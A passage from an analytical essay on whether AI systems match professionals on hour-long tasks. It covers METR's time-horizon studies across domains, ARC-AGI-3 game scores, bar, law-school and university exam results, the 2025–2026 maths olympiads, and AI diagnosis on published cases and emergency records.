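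METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar divide inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to work out what an adversary would do. The report counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view, since it describes agents doing far more than an hour of work in a real company.

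In November 2026 METR published results on tasks chosen because they need judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures support the sceptics on work that needs judgement, but they don't show how long a task models can handle. A person might need an hour or several days to design a good test, and a model that can't do it may lack the judgement rather than the ability to keep working.

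The models are getting better at this too. METR rated the test designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That seems to conflict with the finding that none was useful, unless a design can be nearly good enough and still not worth using. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

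Anthropic's research would be a useful third case alongside OpenAI's and Google's, but the public evidence is thin. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as before. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index behind its estimate covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and says Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

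## The view that each kind of work has its own horizon

Some people think that how close AI systems are to matching professionals on one-hour tasks depends on the kind of work, so a time horizon means little unless readers know which work it describes. Within one company, OpenAI's agents succeeded at between 25% and 79% of tasks, depending on the type of task. The differences across fields are much larger. A system could solve competition mathematics problems that take people well over an hour, yet only handle train-booking tasks that take them a minute or two.

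METR holds a version of this view, although people cite its results on software tasks to show that AI's horizon is longer than an hour. METR also produced the main evidence that other kinds of work have different horizons.

### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses nine existing benchmarks rather than new experiments. Each benchmark had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long its tasks take people. The table shows where the human times came from for some of the main benchmarks.

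| Benchmark | Type of task | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | Average of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | Contest problems | A METR researcher timed himself and got 24 of 28 right |
| Mock AIME | A three-hour maths exam with 15 questions | An estimate of how candidates should divide their time |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | The researcher's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
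| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Computer use from screen images | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Computer use through the page's code | Recordings of people doing the tasks |

These times vary in quality, and they are for people with different levels of skill and familiarity with the work. The SWE-bench Verified times are for engineers who know the code, who are much faster than the newcomers METR times on its own tasks, so an hour on SWE-bench Verified is more work than an hour on METR's set. For the maths exam, METR assumed a contestant at about the level of the top 250 in the United States. The best contestants would need less time, so using their times would make the models' horizons shorter.

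METR also lengthened some of the times to allow for human failure. People succeed at about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divides each time by 0.72, and a two-minute task counts as about two minutes and 46 seconds. The adjusted time estimates how long people would spend in total, on average, if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded.

Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of METR's curve. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

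Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and a model scores 60%. Assuming a slope of 0.6, the model's horizon is 107 minutes, because the curve then predicts success on 85% of the short tasks, 62% of the middle ones and 33% of the long ones, which averages 60%. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would be 93 minutes, so the assumption makes little difference. But if the model scores 90%, the horizon is about 19 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about seven hours with a slope of 1.2, although no task in the set takes longer than four hours. Horizons far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks are therefore unreliable. When METR applied the method to its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of its normal ones and always within a factor of two.

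The best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, programming puzzles and METR's software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, meaning work on ordinary programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to two and a half minutes if 100 minutes is typical of the other fields. They were growing at a similar rate but were roughly two years behind.

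METR had to measure self-driving differently. It used reports from Tesla drivers and counted an hour's driving without the human taking over as success on a one-hour task. If the human has to take over every k minutes on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the chance of driving t minutes without help is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that needs help once an hour on average has a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled only about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for the maths exam. METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't get the data to include Waymo.

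The study's horizon lengths are now out of date, since METR's software horizon rose from about 100 minutes in the study to about twelve hours by February 2026. The size of the differences between fields is more useful, although it rests on few fields. Only the two computer-use benchmarks had very short horizons, and METR had detailed results for neither. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. It also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

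We also can't tell from a short horizon why a system fails. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had made a correct and detailed plan. More accurate clicking would fix many of those failures without making the agent any better at long tasks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they work through the page's code, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation.

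### When longer tasks are no harder

Measuring a time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI systems, and the slope of METR's curve shows whether they are. Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 if the slope is 0.6, but by only 1.28 if it is 0.25. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models on it had slopes below 0.25.

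Questions about videos failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.14. METR calculates that the model's success rate would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The benchmark has no videos close to that length, and a 17-hour horizon would be almost useless as a measure of what the model can do.

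The length of a video is a poor guide to human effort too, since a person can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore tried a benchmark that records how much of each video matters for the question. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by less than one percentage point each time the relevant footage doubled, a change too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't usually take more steps than questions about short ones.

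A job's price can also be a poor guide to whether an AI system will succeed at it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly related to what the jobs paid. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem similar to tasks on which length does predict success.

How well a model handles an hour of legal research may depend on why the work takes an hour. If the sources are long, the task may be little harder for a model than one that takes twenty minutes, since models read quickly. If each step of the reasoning depends on the one before, the model has more chances to go wrong.

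Slopes can also change as models improve. On the science questions, human time seemed to predict difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions a strong model gets wrong may be badly worded or have wrong answers in the key, and such faults have little to do with how long a person needs to answer. METR suggests that a plain percentage is more informative in these cases. For one-hour tasks, that would be the success rate on tasks that take people about an hour, where the data exist.

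### Why short tasks still need people

In a spring 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people continued to do so much short work if AI systems had a one-hour horizon. Most emails take less than an hour to write, for example, but people still write them. The essay gives three reasons, and the most important is probably that horizons depend on the field.

Chess is the most striking example of this view. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, calculated that, measured on chess, the programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. His calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human thinking time, but it still shows how badly a horizon from one field can mislead about others. A program beat the world's best players at chess in 1997, but none did so at Go until 2016.

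Epoch's second reason is reliability. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80%, and extending the curve to 99% gives less than a minute. The people METR tested also failed about half of the one-hour tasks, but often for reasons that Epoch thinks don't apply to models, such as boredom.

The remaining reason is that real tasks are tied to other tasks and depend on knowledge that the AI system lacks. To answer an email about a job, the system would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. To follow up on last week's meeting, it would have to know what people said there. Giving the system this knowledge might mean recording conversations at work, which would raise privacy problems.

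This last point means that a one-hour horizon can be accurate and still cover few of the things an office worker does in an hour. It doesn't show that AI systems fail at one-hour tasks as METR defines them, since a freelancer new to the project couldn't answer the email in ten minutes either.

### Learning the rules of a new game

Ngo listed learning the rules of new games among his one-hour tasks. AI systems with long software horizons were extremely bad at one version of this task in early 2026 but improved within months.

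*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player is given a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The player has to find out by experiment what the shapes are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

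The organisation behind the test recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. Participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, so the games are much shorter than the tasks Ngo had in mind.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level, compared with the median for people who completed that level. A model that finishes every level in no more actions than the median scores 100%. The table gives the best scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games under its standard conditions, which are the same for every company's models.

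| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

At the launch in March, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%, including Claude Opus 4.6. That model has a twelve-hour software horizon but made almost no progress on games that an untrained person works out in minutes, so using the horizon to predict how it would do on a ten-minute game would have given a completely wrong answer.

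The low scores were partly due to the test setup, not only to weak reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI instead let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record of a game when it grew too large. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

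The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is probably unfair to Opus 5, because its score is for the unpublished games and Sol's must be for the published ones. Sol's score tripled with these settings, and under standard conditions it had scored 13.3% on the published games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

GPT-6 Astra gained even more, scoring 99.9% on the unpublished games when ARC Prize let it use the same kind of memory. At its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games.

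Astra's two scores suit different comparisons. The 62.7% is better for ranking models, since every company's model gets the same equipment. The 99.9% is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, because a person who plays a game for ten minutes also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. By that score, AI went from almost nothing to the level of an ordinary person at these games in six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival companies can't use the software behind the higher score. That is a problem for ranking models, but it doesn't make Astra any worse at the games.

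Other kinds of help are harder to accept. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its scaffold was hand-designed for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had already worked out much of the first game, so the 97.1% is little evidence of whether the model could learn a new one. Zeng and colleagues use a more general scaffold, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. They report about 99% with Anthropic's models, but only on the published games, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result.

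Even a perfect score would leave much of Ngo's example untested. The games have fixed rules and no element of chance, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity of the real world. They don't test whether a system can learn a new board game from a rulebook while playing with people who interpret the rules differently. The fast progress also fits METR's warning about benchmarks, since a program can score these games immediately.

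Models released since September don't necessarily improve at everything together. In December 2026, thezvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, had the intelligence but was a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether ability has a unit

Some critics go further and doubt that AI ability has a proper unit of measurement, even within one field. A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able, even though minutes can be added and divided. A trainee might need four hours for a research note that a solicitor finishes in one, but few people would call the solicitor four times as good a lawyer.

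Measuring progress in minutes gives odd results with METR's figures. The horizon grew by about six hours and 40 minutes from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5. A single new version would therefore count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The same step looks ordinary when counted in doublings: it is about 1.2, compared with about 2.4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index works more like a count of doublings, so steady progress on it appears as accelerating growth in hours. The data don't show whether hours or doublings are the right measure of progress.

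One explanation for the rapid growth is that the time a person needs may rise steeply as a task gets harder for them, from seconds for a familiar sum to weeks for a problem in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. If so, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will gain more time on METR's scale with each step. A defender of the scale can answer that employers pay for time, so the hours matter even if they don't measure intelligence. But a system that does tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much to an employer, who also cares how often it fails and how much background it needs.

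The objection is serious for claims about how fast AI is improving or whether progress has sped up, but it matters much less for whether a system can do one-hour tasks. Measuring that requires only a set of tasks that take a particular group of people about an hour, and a count of how many the system does well enough. The result will still differ between kinds of work, such as exam papers and errands.

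## Whether high marks in exams show professional skill

Exams allow a cleaner comparison between AI systems and people than most one-hour tasks, because a marker can grade a model's answers the same way as a candidate's. Ngo counted exams among his one-hour tasks, so a high mark is direct evidence of ability on one of them. People disagree about whether it is also evidence of ability in the work that the exam qualifies people to do.

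### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. The researchers who ran the test called the result "a watershed moment", according to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

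Half the marks in the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions, which candidates answer over six hours. The other half come from six essays, written in three hours, and two 90-minute exercises based on materials supplied with the question. These exercises are the part of the exam most like the SRA's research note. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. It took six minutes in all, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024).

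In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) asked which candidates the model had outscored. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its percentile figure. He found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. The table gives his estimates of GPT-4's percentile against four groups.

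| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant to professional skill, since only people who pass become lawyers, but it is a rough estimate. Martínez had no data on the written marks of people who passed, so he left out everyone with a written mark below 135, although some of them pass by doing well on the multiple-choice half. He estimates that 31% of first-time candidates get a written mark below 135 and 42% get one below GPT-4's 140, so about a sixth of the remaining 69% did worse than GPT-4.

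The written mark is doubtful. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers were the model's. If official markers had given GPT-4 nine points fewer, it would have dropped to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half. It would still have passed, because most states that use the exam require only 270 points. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

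Martínez did confirm the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of questions correctly compared with the original 75.7%. He also found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right when he just asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and worked examples. That difference would move it from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th.

Percentiles can make a modest improvement look very large. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested both models on a 2022 exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 got 54% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 75%, which raised the result from the 8th to the 88th percentile among 1,302 trainees. A gain of 21 percentage points was enough to overtake four fifths of the trainees because most of their scores must have been close together.

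### Scripts marked among students'

Universities have since run better-controlled tests, in which markers don't know that some of the answers they are grading come from AI. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams under fake student names. Markers failed to detect 94% of them, according to IET's *Exam markers unable to detect AI answers in university papers*. The model did better than real students in first- and second-year modules but worse in the third year, according to BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests*.

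Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, hid the model's work more carefully. They gave the version of ChatGPT current in March 2025 all 33 questions from that year's eight first-year maths exams at University College London. They collected five answers to each question, copied them by hand into exam scripts and mixed the scripts with the students'. The model averaged 71.1 out of 100, a low first-class mark, and the 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

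The model's marks differed widely between subjects. It scored 86 in multivariable calculus, where students averaged 64, but only 54 in integration, where they averaged 67. In integration it lost marks for using results that students don't usually learn until their third year. Walker and colleagues hadn't given it the course notes, and they expect it would have done much better with them. The low mark is therefore better evidence that the model didn't know the course than that it couldn't integrate.

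A physics study at Durham University also found that results depend on the type of work. Human markers gave AI-written essays an average of 66.4 and students' essays 66.2, but gave AI-written programs 40.7, below the students' average. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also reports that AI markers, unlike human markers, gave AI-written essays lower marks than students' essays.

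Law professors at the University of Maryland have given OpenAI models their final exams and graded them on the same curve as their students. In spring 2025, o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, the older GPT-4 Turbo had got grades between B+ and D. The professors acknowledge in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) that the grading wasn't truly blind.

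In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, a B+ and five grades of A or A- on eight law school exams. The professors who tested it call this "far short of superhuman" and suggest that progress on law exams may have stalled, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The evidence for a stall is weak. If an A is worth 4 points and each step up or down is a third of a point, GPT-5.5 averaged about 3.9 and the earlier model o3 about 3.8. The professors' reading depends on excusing o3's two lowest grades, which raises its average to 4.0. One of those grades was low because they failed to give o3 part of the instructions. A difference of a tenth of a point over eight exams could easily be chance, as the professors acknowledge, and no model can score higher than an A+.

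On either reading, recent models match good law students on a law school's own exams. Practising lawyers didn't take these exams, and they might do worse than students who had just spent a term on the subject.

### The mathematics olympiads of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for students under 20, has official human scores and difficult new problems every year. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. That allows up to 90 minutes per problem on average, which is close to a one-hour task. Contestants must write full proofs, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42.

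In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28, but people had to translate the problems for them first, and some problems took them up to three days. A year later a version of DeepMind's Gemini model scored 35 within the contestants' time limit and without the translation, as Willison notes. The table lists later results.

| Year | System | Score | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Official |
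| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | Not an official entry |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Official |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu, or RedNote) | 42 | Official |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's own test |

In 2025 the contest's coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the criteria they use for students, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI didn't enter. The two official results of 2026 came through a separate process for AI companies, which received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. Deedy Das, an investor, ran the other four models himself. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked those models' answers, and that much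 of the press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent.

The rise from 35 to 42 probably isn't due to an easier paper. Students needed 35 points for a gold medal in 2025 but only 29 in 2026, so the later paper seems to have been harder for them. Only seven of the 666 contestants in 2026 got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*.

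The rules barred people from giving the systems hints, editing their answers or choosing between several solutions. But the companies haven't published how much computing power the systems used or how many attempts they made, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes. These figures would matter to anyone paying for the answers, but they don't count against the systems on Ngo's scale, which limits only the human's time.

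Olympiad results are strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems of about an hour's length. They are weaker evidence of how AI compares with professional mathematicians, because the contestants are exceptional students who train for this kind of problem. The organisers also choose problems that have a known solution and that markers can grade. A research problem may take months, and mathematicians may not know in advance whether it has an answer.

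### Testing for contamination

Contamination may have raised GPT-4's mark in the bar exam. The exam's administrators had already released the multiple-choice questions, so the model's training data could have included them. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that nobody outside OpenAI can judge the result properly because the company gave no details of how it assembled that data.

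The best protection against leaked questions is a new exam that the model takes before the questions circulate. The maths exams at University College London, the Maryland law finals and the olympiad all come close to this, and they show that AI systems can get high marks without leaked questions. The 2026 olympiad still left a small risk, because the companies received the problems only after the students had finished. Solutions could have appeared online by then, and a deadline only limits the time for finding them.

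New questions can still resemble old ones, and an examiner who sets the same subject every year will probably repeat some patterns. Researchers can test whether a model relies on these patterns by changing a detail in published questions so that the familiar answers become wrong, then measuring how far its score falls. In a medical exam, for example, they could replace the correct diagnosis with "none of the other answers". Someone who understands the case rules out the remaining diagnoses and picks the new option, but a model that has only learned which diagnosis usually goes with those symptoms may pick the closest one left.

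Interpreting the fall in score also requires a human baseline. Suppose a model drops from 90% to 75% on the altered questions. If doctors drop from 80% to 65% on the same questions, the new versions are harder. If doctors drop only to 78%, most of the model's fall comes from something specific to the model. It may have memorised the original questions, or it may have learned shortcuts that work on most exam questions of that type, which would be just as misleading about its ability with patients.

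At Maryland, o3 got its lowest grade, a B, on the administrative law exam. It answered as if courts still followed *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that told them to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The US Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, but that ruling wasn't in o3's training data. A lawyer who made the same mistake in a real opinion could seriously harm the client, although a model that can look up recent cases would be less likely to make it.

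### Whether exam marks predict the work

Critics argue that exams overstate professional skill even when the papers are new, because the examiner has already done part of the job. The examiner has chosen which facts to include, stated the question, and settled on an answer that a marker will recognise. A client may leave out the most important fact and ask about the wrong problem. Some exams reproduce a little of this difficulty. The SRA, for example, includes irrelevant sources in its research exercise, but the candidate still knows that the file contains everything needed.

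Martínez also doubts that a high mark on the bar exam shows a lawyer's skill. The exam covers general legal principles instead of the law of any one state, and lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without books, while a model has trained on so much text that the exam is in effect open-book.

The usual reply is that almost all of these objections apply to human candidates too. Law graduates also pass the bar exam by answering tidy questions with known answers, and the state then lets them practise. On this argument, anyone who trusts the exam for people should trust it for models too, and critics who dismiss models' scores should explain why regulators still use the exam to license people.

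The reply depends on exam marks being as informative about a model as they are about a person. A regulator can rely on a few hours of written answers because people who answer well tend to have other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A graduate who can explain a filing deadline in an exam can usually also phone a client, notice that a letter is missing from the file and remember what happened last week. A model may have learned to write the explanation without gaining any of these other abilities.

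A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead an employer. Suppose new solicitors who score 60 in the exam get an average of 60 from their supervisors for their work, and each ten extra exam marks go with five more for work. An employer would expect someone who scored 90 in the exam to get about 75 for work. Now suppose models that score 60 in the exam average 30 for work, and each ten extra exam marks go with only two more. A model that scored 90 would then get 36 for work. The employer's prediction would be 39 points too high, even though the model's exam result was genuine and so was the link between exams and work in people.

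Exam results give some sign that abilities go together differently in models than in people. At University College London, students' marks were highly correlated across modules. The students' averages for the eight modules ranged from 64 to 75, while the model's ranged from 54 to 86. GPT-4's bar exam results were similarly uneven. Its multiple-choice mark was 14 points above the average for first-time candidates. A person with that mark would normally be expected to get an above-average written mark too, but GPT-4's was about four points below average. Many people also have uneven results, so a single exam is weak evidence of a difference between models and people.

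These signs come from older models, and the unevenness may be shrinking. GPT-5.5's lowest grade at Maryland was a B+. Recent models also do well on at least one task that is closer to a professional's work than an exam is. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors compared AI models' answers with other professors' answers, to test whether the models could tutor students in contract law. The professors didn't know who had written each answer, and they preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. But explaining contract law is a large part of what exams test, and the models again received a written question, so the result doesn't show that they could advise a client.

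Settling the question would take exam results and workplace results for the same models in the same subject. A law firm could give newly qualified solicitors and a range of models a new research exercise as an exam, then give them all the same requests from real clients, with the disordered files left as they arrived. Partners would grade the advice without knowing who wrote it. The models would have to include weaker ones, because the best now score so near full marks on many exams that their results hardly differ. If the link between exam marks and quality of advice were the same for models as for solicitors, firms could treat a model's mark much as they treat a graduate's. Hospitals could run the same comparison with a medical exam and the diagnosis of real patients.

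## Whether diagnosis on written cases carries over to patients

Diagnosing a patient is one of Ngo's one-hour tasks, but most studies of AI diagnosis use written case reports. To produce such a report, a doctor first has to question and examine the patient, choose tests and decide which findings matter. In several studies, AI models have identified the disease from written cases more often than doctors did. The dispute is about how well these results predict AI performance on patients when no doctor has done that work first.

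### Microsoft's step-by-step cases

The strongest result on written cases comes from a test that requires some of that work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that both doctors and AI systems can attempt. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

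A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper. It releases a finding only if the player asks for it, and it refuses vague requests. When a player orders a test that isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. Doctors who checked 508 of its answers thought eight might be problematic, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the player's final diagnosis and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same as for the published one.

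The test also adds up what each investigation would cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit. For medical tests, a language model converts the order into standard US billing codes and looks up the prices in a large health system's 2023 list. Without a cost count, a player could do well by ordering every scan available.

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors who debate each step. One, for example, argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. The table compares MAI-DxO with physicians and with OpenAI models without the panel.

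| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians' investigations cost about $14,900 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $3,000 for the budget version of MAI-DxO. One case shows where some of the savings came from. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

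The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. They worked without search engines, reference works or colleagues, because an online search might have led them to the published case. They had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, whereas Ngo's definition would give an expert the full hour. More time and a medical library would surely have helped the physicians, but they would have had to quadruple their score to match MAI-DxO, and the best of them got 41%.

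Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. The physicians attempted only the newest 56 cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on those cases as on the older ones.

A harder problem is that none of the patients in Microsoft's test is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so it can't show how often a system would suspect a serious disease that isn't there. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten of them are seriously ill. A system that catches all ten but also suspects serious illness in 10% of the others would send 99 people for needless medical tests. That tendency would hardly lower its accuracy in Microsoft's test. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the results have since passed peer review, but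 they still come from a simulation.

### Real emergency records

Hospital records avoid part of this problem because they come from ordinary patients and nobody has tidied them up for teaching. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians, the senior grade in US hospitals, worked from text alone and each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which ones came from AI. The table shows how often the lists contained the correct diagnosis or something very close.

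| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, it was right about only two more. The model seems to have been most useful when there was little information and many diseases were still possible. The claims for it became more modest between versions of the study. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the version published in *Science* removed "Superhuman" from the title.

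Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objects in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Both points are fair, because the records were untidy but hospital staff had already talked to the patients and written down what seemed important.

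Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in the same collection of comments that the study doesn't analyse which patients the model misdiagnoses. Its mistakes could be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. At triage o1 missed the diagnosis in only 25 cases, which is probably too few to find such a pattern.

### AMIE's consultations with actors and patients

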